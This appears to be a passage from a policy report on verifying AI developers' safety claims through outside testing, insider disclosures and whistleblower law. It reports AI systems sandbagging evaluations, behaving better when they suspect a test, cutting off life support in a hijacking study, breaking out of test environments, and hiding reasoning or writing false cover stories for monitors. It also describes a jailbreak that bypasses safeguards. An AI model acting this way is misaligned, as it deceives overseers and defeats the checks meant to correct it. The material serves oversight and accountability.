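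The security company Gray Swan keeps a broader record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 78 reports on individual models in November 2026. Its tests of chemical and biological safeguards covered 54 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Like the CAISI studies, the tracker lets readers compare a developer that publishes little with one that publishes a lot, using the same questions, which neither developer helped choose.

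### Failures and clean results

If a tester gets a model to do something dangerous and others can repeat it, they have proved that that version can fail in that way. The developer can still argue that the failure is rare or that the harm would be small.

A test that finds no failures proves much less than one that finds some. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, and that limit applies only to the kinds of request tested. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an extreme example. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked the model directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied 0.3% of the time. A test of 100 such requests would have a 74% chance of finding no failures (0.997¹⁰⁰). When they used one simple technique, which they reused without changes,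 the model complied with up to 99.4% of the requests.

For the same reason, the leaderboard shows only that FAR.AI didn't break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the methods and money it used, not that they are secure. The result is still somewhat informative, because the same testers broke two other leading models.

Outside tests can contradict what a developer concludes from its internal testing. If a company announces that its safeguards are robust and an outsider gets past them for $300, the announcement is wrong, or at least out of date. The company may still have run every test it described, however, and a good result would not prove that it ran any. Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals of direct requests suggest that Moonshot trained it to refuse them. That is some evidence of safety work, but not of any particular test. Outside tests also cannot show what Moonshot knew about the weakness on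 the day of release, or which models it runs internally.

### Models that recognize a test

A test that finds no problems is useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Modern models are trained at length by software that grades their answers and rewards high scores, so noticing signs of a grader can help them score higher. Many tests are full of these signs, such as an oddly convenient chance to misbehave or a company with no history.

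In the life-support study, Grok 4.7 described its surroundings as a simulation in three-quarters of its episodes before any attack arrived, compared with one in fourteen for Grok 4.6 under the same prompt.

Suppose that a model recognizes a share *r* of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining trials are then informative, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). With 300 clean trials, the limit would stay close to 1% at Grok 4.6's rate of recognition but rise to 4% at Grok 4.7's. If a model recognized every trial, a clean result would provide no evidence about its behavior in real use. A model may also recognize a test without writing that it has, which would make the true *r* higher than testers count.

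In most of the episodes where Grok 4.7 cut off life support under the trusted framing, it had already written that the setting was a simulation. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* therefore rejects the strong claim that newer models pass because they know it is a test. The model's recognition of the simulation also makes its failures harder to interpret, since a model that believes nobody is in danger might act differently with real people. But it would be rash to count on that, and a model that sometimes takes a simulation for real may also make the opposite mistake.

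When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the results can also shift in other directions. OpenAI describes a model that correctly guesses it is in a test of alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience, and so follows a dangerous instruction it should have refused. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, from Apollo Research, reports that in tests before its 2025 release, GPT-5 sometimes did badly on purpose to avoid losing abilities. So a low score on a test of dangerous ability may not be reassuring either.

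Making tests more realistic helps, but changing what the model believes is a better remedy. Researchers who can modify a model's internal activity can look for the pattern that goes with "this is a test" and suppress it. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, and misaligned behavior increased moderately, according to the system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The model had apparently been behaving somewhat better because it suspected a test. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of the same model. According to Ivanov's post, this was because Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

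Any laboratory with the skill could run Anthropic's experiment on GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only SpaceXAI and those it gives access can run it on Grok. As models get better at recognizing tests, clean results will therefore become less informative faster for closed models than for open ones.

### Terms of service and the safe harbor proposal

Testing a closed model for dangerous behavior usually means breaking its terms of service. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025, for example, told users not to bypass safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team or had xAI's permission. A company can suspend a researcher's account for this in the middle of a study, a risk that researchers avoid when they run open-weight models on their own servers. The company could also threaten to sue for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against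 hacking. Such lawsuits are unlikely, but a university's lawyers may still worry about them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers make two promises. The legal promise is not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows the company's rules for reporting problems. Many technology companies already made this promise to people who look for ordinary security flaws, but few made it to people who study what a model can be prompted to produce. The technical promise is not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Since a company can't easily tell who is a researcher, a university or another trusted body could vet people beforehand, and anyone who lost an account could appeal.

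Developers already had programs that gave chosen researchers access. Longpre and colleagues argued that these are a poor substitute, because the company decides who gets in and may prefer people who won't embarrass it. This objection is strongest for the developers that publish least.

A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommended a standard form for reporting flaws, programs at each developer that accept reports on a broad range of flaws and protect the people who send them, and a shared center to pass reports on to every company affected. Software security has had such arrangements for decades. AI needs the shared center at least as much, because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others.

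Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though the scope of the protection remained somewhat unclear. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for a general method of getting past its biological safeguards, but participants had to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Google launched a reward program for flaws in its AI products in October 2025 but excluded jailbreaks. These programs help companies fix their products, but the public may never hear about the flaws.

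More companies have promised some protection to outside testers by signing the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators to whom they give access for monitoring their riskiest models after release. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure and must not misuse users' data. xAI has signed the chapter, and this is its clearest commitment to outside testers. The promise is narrower than a safe harbor because it doesn't protect outsiders who test a model through an ordinary account.

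Developers mainly object that open permission to test models would protect attackers. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon sends the same requests as someone checking whether the model gives them, and could claim to be a researcher when caught. A company that had to prove bad intent before closing an account might act too late.

Supporters reply that the protection depends on conduct an attacker would avoid, such as reporting the flaw promptly and not using the results to do harm. The company could still sue anyone who breaks those conditions. Terms of service don't deter serious criminals much anyway, because they can open another account under a false name, whereas a researcher who publishes under a real name has a lot to lose.

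This reply is convincing about lawsuits, since a company gives up very little by promising not to sue honest people. It is less convincing about account suspensions. A company has to decide within minutes whether to suspend an account, long before anyone has published or reported anything, so a promise not to suspend researchers is workable mainly for people vetted in advance. Vetting leaves out amateurs, who were among the first to notice what was wrong with Grok 4.

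Neither proposal solves a problem specific to open-weight models, which is that copies already released keep their flaws. The developer of a closed model can repair a flaw for every user at once, but a report to an open-weight developer can improve only the next version, and only if the developer acts on it. When DeepSeek released a later version, V4 Pro, the old public jailbreak still worked on it.

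## What insiders have disclosed

Outside testers could not tell whether DeepSeek tried a well-known jailbreak on V4 Pro before releasing it. Anyone who worked on the release would know, but nobody at DeepSeek appears to have spoken about it. Most insiders who have talked publicly about safety at a frontier developer worked for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Insiders usually mix firsthand accounts with opinions about their employer and forecasts about AI. To check a claim of internal testing, an outsider needs the firsthand accounts, preferably supported by a document or a second witness.

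| Disclosure | Who spoke, and to whom | Main first-hand claim | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, 2024 | OpenAI staff, to the press | Criticizing OpenAI could cost leavers their shares | OpenAI dropped the terms |
| GPT-4 in India, 2024 | A former OpenAI researcher, to the press | A test went ahead without the safety board's approval | Microsoft confirmed it |
| xAI's safety work, February 2026 | Two anonymous former employees, to the press | The safety team had little life left in it | None on testing |
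| Resignation from Anthropic, September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, to the public | Colleagues fear a catastrophe within years | Current staff agreed |
| Warnings before the Hugging Face hack, September 2026 | Two anonymous OpenAI employees, to executives and later the press | Executives put the release schedule first | Reporters saw the emails |
| Dismissals at OpenAI, October 2026 | Three named researchers, to OpenAI's oversight bodies and the public | What OpenAI told them when it fired them | OpenAI disputes their account |
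| Unreleased models, November 2026 | More than two dozen anonymous sources, to the press | The newest models are hard to control in tests | Neither company denied it |

### OpenAI in 2024

In spring 2024, OpenAI employees revealed that the company had asked staff to sign agreements not to disparage it, and that they could lose their shares if they spoke out. After some pushback, OpenAI said it would release past employees from the agreements, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for the change but warned that staff might still fear being fired or sued. The agreements also make the earlier silence of former staff hard to interpret, because they had a financial reason to say nothing.

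In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. Six of them withheld their names. The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, to set up anonymous reporting to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. They didn't accuse any company of a particular lapse. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee.

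One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, also made an accusation that others could check. He told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. Microsoft denied using the model there, then investigated further and confirmed his account. No outsider could have established this from the product, since users in India saw only a search engine.

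Some of Kokotajlo's other statements are harder to use as evidence. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's lobbyists and communications staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish, and that this had a "chilling effect" on work about the risks of artificial general intelligence. He may well have seen that happen. He also said that several colleagues had resigned because they thought OpenAI was not ready for such AI, but he was guessing at their reasons and acknowledged that he couldn't speak for all of them.

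In July, employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of its latest model, GPT-4o, into one week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. Whistleblower Network News reported that anonymous insiders had also filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. It also reported that five lawmakers then asked OpenAI about its employee agreements.

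OpenAI had already dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, that year in a dispute much like the one in 2026. He said the company's official reason was a leak, because he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. He said it also told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't written a memo about weak security. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, cautioned that this was one side of the story and that OpenAI had not replied to it.

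### Former xAI staff

In February 2026, two former employees of xAI criticized its safety work in The Verge. One said safety was "a dead org" at the company, and the other said Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship.

Both people were in a position to know whether xAI had a working safety team. But "dead" could mean that the team had no staff or that managers ignored it. By then xAI had published test results for three versions of Grok 4, so unless it fabricated them, someone there was still running tests. Neither remark helps establish which tests xAI ran before it released Grok 4 in July 2025, or whether it ran them properly. To settle that, a former employee would have to name a test and say when xAI ran it.

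### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

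Most of what Coxon wrote was opinion or forecast. He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, and believed the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. He reported first-hand that some of the people building AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. He did not accuse Anthropic of skipping a test or hiding a result. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), he worked in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He may therefore have seen little of the safety testing that comes later.

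The most informative statement came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In a reply reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning much more capable models. Hubinger would know if there were one, and he had no obvious reason to embarrass his employer. Two current employees also agreed with Coxon in public, which shows that his fears are not eccentric within the company, although it doesn't make his forecasts any easier to check.

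Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and The News International credited the resignation with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation. New York City Council speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify on 5 October at a hearing on a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

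### Warnings before the Hugging Face hack

A less famous disclosure is much better evidence. Months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned senior executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. The New York Times saw the messages and published the story on 29 September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the story's opening.

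The emails show what the employees warned about, that executives knew, and what reason the executives gave. The two employees also said that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards, but their word is the only evidence for this. The company's own technical report, published in August, makes the warning look justified. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the hack, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

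In *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, 杨 (2026) summarizes the reply from OpenAI's spokesperson, who said the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for them, but needs to improve faster. The two employees had reached the top of the company without any special channel, and their warning made no difference. The Future of Life Institute's scores for whistleblowing policies cannot show whether managers will act on a warning, because managers can ignore it even when a good policy helps it reach them.

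The two employees' disclosure also revealed a gap in what OpenAI had told Congress. Representative Greg Casar had written to the company about its security, and its reply of 31 August didn't mention the emails, according to a later letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating from outside. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

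OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't connect the firings to METR or the hack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It has not published the policies it says they broke or the evidence that they did so.

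Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research group Redwood Research. OpenAI reportedly suspected them of passing model designs to an outside expert. The article also says the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had some reason to worry about leaks.

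The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, published on 8 October. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each of them had a different story:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still inventing its rules for the investigation as it went along.
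- Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations, by his account in Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.
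- Wang says that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking a story to The Information about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They point out that the article damaged their own efforts to limit such designs. They also mention a rumor about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

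The two accounts may be compatible. Balesni acknowledges sharing edited materials with outsiders, and OpenAI may have had a written rule against it that nobody had enforced before. The company could then be right about the rule even if, as the researchers say, everyone worked that way. The use of disappearing messages doesn't settle the matter, because people use them to hide misconduct and also to keep ordinary conversations private. The deleted messages may also have been the best evidence for either side.

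It is also unclear whether the three are whistleblowers. A lawyer quoted by Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, doubted that the law protects people who take information to private safety groups. None of the three had publicly accused OpenAI of skipping a test or hiding a result. Their letter does mention that Korbak had investigated why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder for people to monitor. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, and two co-authors note that OpenAI's own paper on GPT-6 Astra also describes the model as harder to monitor, so the researchers confirmed something the company had published.

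Twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising concerns. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but in mid-November OpenAI announced that METR would be one of four outside assessors working inside the company.

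They also warned that the firings would make their former colleagues afraid to speak. That is plausible, because the company fired them without explaining publicly what they did wrong. An employee who can't tell what is allowed will probably say much less than the rules permit, even when an outside expert could have helped.

### The sources who spoke to Axios

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their newest internal models. Its sources were more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates, some of them from outside the companies.

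The sources described results that neither company had published in this form. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. The sources also gave opinions, such as the fear that executives would choose profits over safety. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

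Neither company denied the report. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". These replies make the report's general account more credible. But the report includes no test names, scores or figures for how often any model hid its reasoning, so when one of these models is released, readers won't be able to compare its system card with what the sources saw.

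### What only insiders can reveal

An insider may be able to say from memory whether a developer loosened a threshold after seeing the score or whether the managers who approved a release had read the results.

Insiders' disclosures since 2024 provide evidence on some points. Kokotajlo showed that a test on users went ahead before the responsible board had approved it. The employees who spoke about GPT-4o said the testers had little time, and the two who emailed OpenAI's executives showed that a launch schedule had taken priority over a specific warning.

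None of these disclosures clearly shows a developer suppressing a bad test result, although that is probably what outsiders worry about most. Developers may rarely do it, but it may also be easy to hide, because only a few people see the full results and the company can describe leaving one out as ordinary editing.

Testimony is also much better at refuting a claim of internal testing than at confirming one. One credible witness can show that a developer skipped a test it claimed to have run. But employees who saw their company run its tests properly seldom call a reporter, and if they did, readers would suspect the company had sent them. Hendrycks was in that position when he defended xAI in July 2025.

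### Reasons for caution

Most insiders see only part of a company. A researcher who trains models may not know what the biosecurity team found, and a tester may not know why a manager overruled a result. Coxon could truthfully say that he saw little concern for safety even if another team was working hard on it. Insiders see even less when a company keeps secrets from its own staff.

Insiders' motives can also bias what they disclose, in either direction. Someone who has just lost a job may want to hurt the company, and may remember events in the way that hurts it most. But staff at these companies often own shares and lose money if the public loses confidence, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. Some skeptics suspect that frightening stories about AI are advertising, since they make the products sound powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and someone leaving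 the company would seem to have little reason to promote it.

Anonymity protects sources but removes much of the information readers need to judge their statements. Readers can't tell whether a source ran the test, read about it or heard about it from a colleague. Twenty-four people may also be repeating what two of them saw. A reporter can check for this by asking each source how they know, but readers have to trust that the reporter did.

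Confidentiality agreements also distort what the public hears, because they usually cover test scores, internal documents and the dates of meetings but not opinions about the company. An employee who wants to warn people without being sued will therefore call the company reckless and leave out the facts that would prove it. The letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni gives no test results and quotes no internal documents, although all three worked on safety.

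Documents solve some of these problems. Two employees emailed OpenAI's executives before anything went wrong, and The New York Times saw what they wrote, so readers don't have to trust their memory or motives. At first, no documents backed Kokotajlo's account of the test in India, which became convincing only when Microsoft checked its own records.

### Who stays silent

The great majority of these disclosures come from companies that already publish a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index and two of the three best scores for whistleblowing policies. One disclosure, which gave little detail, came from xAI, and none came from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai or Mistral.

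OpenAI may have had more to disclose. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's systems were behind more worrying incidents than those of any other company. But a company won't record incidents if it doesn't monitor its models, and without a safety team it has few people who would notice a missing test. DeepSeek has no published safety framework, so its employees would also have no broken promise to report.

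The chance of a disclosure depends heavily on how many people know and how likely each is to speak. Suppose 100 people at one company would know if it had skipped an important test, and each has a 2% chance of telling the public within a year. The chance that at least one of them speaks is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If five people at a second company would know, and each has a 0.5% chance of speaking, the chance of a disclosure is 2.5% (1 − 0.995⁵).

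An outsider who initially sees a 50% chance that each company skipped the test, and then hears nothing for a year, should lower that estimate to about 12% for the first company but only to 49% for the second. Silence from the second company's staff is therefore very weak evidence that it ran the test. The calculation assumes that people decide independently and that nobody makes a false report. But one well-publicized dismissal can deter everybody at once, so the estimate for the first company should be higher than 12%.

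None of the four silent companies has published a full whistleblowing policy, so outsiders know little about how their staff can report a concern. Employees may be using internal channels that work well. In China they may also be reporting to regulators, who would have no duty to tell anyone else.

Chinese AI employees sometimes go public. In July 2025, an anonymous author who claimed to work at Huawei's AI laboratory posted a long essay on GitHub, a site for sharing code, accusing colleagues of copying other companies' models and presenting them as Huawei's own. Huawei has denied copying. The accusation was about honesty in research, not dangerous abilities. The author had no document that others could authenticate and no published company policy against retaliation to rely on.

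Employees take less risk when they speak out together. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in 2026 calling for AI companies to be able to slow down. A petition can show how widely staff share a worry, but not details such as when a test was run or who overruled it. An individual has to disclose those, and whether they dare to may depend on how the law would treat them afterwards.

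## Legal protection for insiders who report

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer broke the law. That is a problem for staff at AI companies, because skipping a danger test is often legal. California's SB 53 protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, and a bill in the US Congress would do the same. The European Union has instead made testing a legal duty for the largest models.

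### California's SB 53

SB 53 added a whistleblower section to California's Labor Code, in force since January 2026. It protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents (the serious failures that developers must report to the state). According to the text on FindLaw, a covered employee may report that the developer has broken SB 53's rules, for example by ignoring its safety framework. The employee may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but does not have to be right.

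The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The section does not protect anyone who goes to the press. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the legal think tank LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and it must share the reports and responses with its directors and officers every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. LawAI warns that if only a few people may use the channel, the company could probably work out who wrote a report, and SB 53 doesn't forbid it from trying. Employees may use the channel if they act in good faith, but the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, which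 is a higher standard. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under this section if the company identified and fired them.

An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to it. The developer then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and has to consider whether colleagues would otherwise be afraid to speak. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. However, Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that the section does not spell out back pay or damages and does not void arbitration agreements, which keep disputes out of court.

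The state can also fine the employer up to $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, takes in that much about every ten minutes.

### The narrow class and the high bar

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed protection for most of these people, the San Francisco Public Press reported, although contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that companies feared that their trade secrets would be exposed and that too many people might use the protections unfairly.

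It is also unclear which employees remain covered. LawAI notes that the protection could cover everyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, so receiving a personal notice is some evidence of being covered.

The employer also has to be a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Others may have passed it since, but an employee who wants to rely on the section may have to prove that their employer has.

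SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting a danger that breaks no law. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, which an employee can rarely calculate beforehand. New York's general whistleblower law requires only a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and LawAI writes that significant harm to one person can be enough. SB 53 does allow a covered employee to report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, so the San Francisco Public Press overstates the law's limits when it describes it as offering no protection before harm occurs.

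Defenders of SB 53 can reply that other staff already had protection. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024) protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 leaves that section intact and extends its reach, because breaking SB 53 is now a violation of law. The section therefore protects a receptionist who learns that the company lied about a danger test and reports it. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against an employee whose relative made such a report, a protection that LawAI's analysis omits.

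The reply is correct that section 1102.5 covers reports of violations of law, but the section doesn't protect contractors or people who report dangers that break no law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls the lack of protection for reporting lawful dangers the most important gap in the statute.

Confidentiality rules also treat the two groups differently. SB 53 forbids a developer to make a contract that would prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. An exception in Section 1102.5 lets employers act against staff who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a company might argue that its unpublished test results are trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 reduces that risk by giving people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation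 of law. The immunity does not clearly cover someone who reports a danger that is legal.

California's limits on non-disparagement agreements have a similar gap. According to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth, an agreement that restricts what employees say about workplace conditions must let them discuss conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. This exception does not cover testing that is careless but lawful.

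### The European Union

The European Commission opened a reporting tool for the AI Act in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to send the AI Office a report and supporting documents. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those eligible. Users can remain anonymous and still exchange messages with officials through a secure inbox.

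Insiders who reported through the European Commission's AI whistleblower tool at first had no legal protection from their employers. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported that the Commission acknowledged this gap and relied on encryption to keep their identities secret. Protection under the EU's Whistleblower Directive was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

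The directive protects a wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors, unpaid trainees, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. Once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that the two were unconnected. People may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent.

Confidentiality agreements cannot take these rights away. A person who reasonably believes that a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking such an agreement, and a report that meets the directive's conditions counts as a lawful disclosure of a trade secret. But the directive covers breaches of EU law, so it is useful here only because the AI Act imposes duties on developers.

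It also works through the national laws of member states, which can do little for someone who works in San Francisco. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that American insiders might take their concerns to the AI Office if no US agency has comparable expertise. They could use the tool, but California's protections probably do not cover reports to a foreign regulator, in which case anonymity would be their main defence.

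### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and independent contractors, past and present, who report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a manager. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists three kinds of reportable problem:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
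- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security

A person who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include getting the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights, and an arbitration agreement could not block the claim.

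The bill has made little progress. In May 2026, the legislative tracker BillTrack50 listed the bill's last action as its referral to a Senate committee a year earlier. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) called the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also mention whistleblower protections in a broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. None of these measures had become law when they wrote in August.

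Other federal proposals could weaken existing protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override them. If Congress cancelled SB 53's duties but left section 1102.5 alone, California employees would keep the right to report violations, but less conduct would count as a violation.

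### Securities law

An employee of an AI developer can already use federal securities law if the developer misled investors. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people whose original information leads to more than $1 million in penalties. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected and don't have to be employees. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that the law can apply when a company violates securities rules in marketing its technology or soliciting investors. The law might cover a developer that told investors it had run a danger test when it hadn't, if the test mattered to their decision, but probably not one that told them nothing.

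Securities law is also unusually strict about confidentiality agreements. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding someone from contacting the agency, so the SEC can punish a company for an agreement even if it never silenced anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. But the rule protects communication with the SEC about securities violations, and the agency has no particular reason to investigate a biological danger that investors don't care about.

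### Staff in China

China has no obvious equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower section. Its Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security and requires the authorities to keep the informant's identity confidential. Employees can also report a chatbot to the internet regulator for breaking the rules on generative AI. But those rules are mainly about content, so an employee who reports that the company didn't test whether its model helps with biological weapons may not be reporting a violation.

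Reporting abroad is riskier, because since 2021 China's criminal law has treated illegally giving trade secrets to a foreign organization as a separate offence. An engineer at DeepSeek or Moonshot who sent test logs to a foreign journalist, or to the AI Office in Brussels, could face prosecution as well as dismissal. People connected with any developer whose models fall under the AI Act can use the EU tool, but it can't protect them from a Chinese court.

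### An engineer discovers a skipped test

Suppose a company with no published safety framework trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and sells it in California and Europe. An engineer who maintains its servers finds that the company never ran a planned test of whether the model could help with biological weapons, and that managers released the model anyway. The table shows what the engineer could report with legal protection, depending on the company's revenue and what it has said in public. The EU column assumes that the engineer works in Europe.

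| The company | California | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has revenue of $200 million and has said nothing about testing | Probably nothing | A breach of the duty to evaluate the model | Only a poor response to a substantial danger |
| Has revenue of $200 million and announced that it ran the test | The false statement | The same breach | The false statement, if it broke federal law |
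| Has revenue of $600 million and no framework | The missing framework | The same breach | As in the first row |
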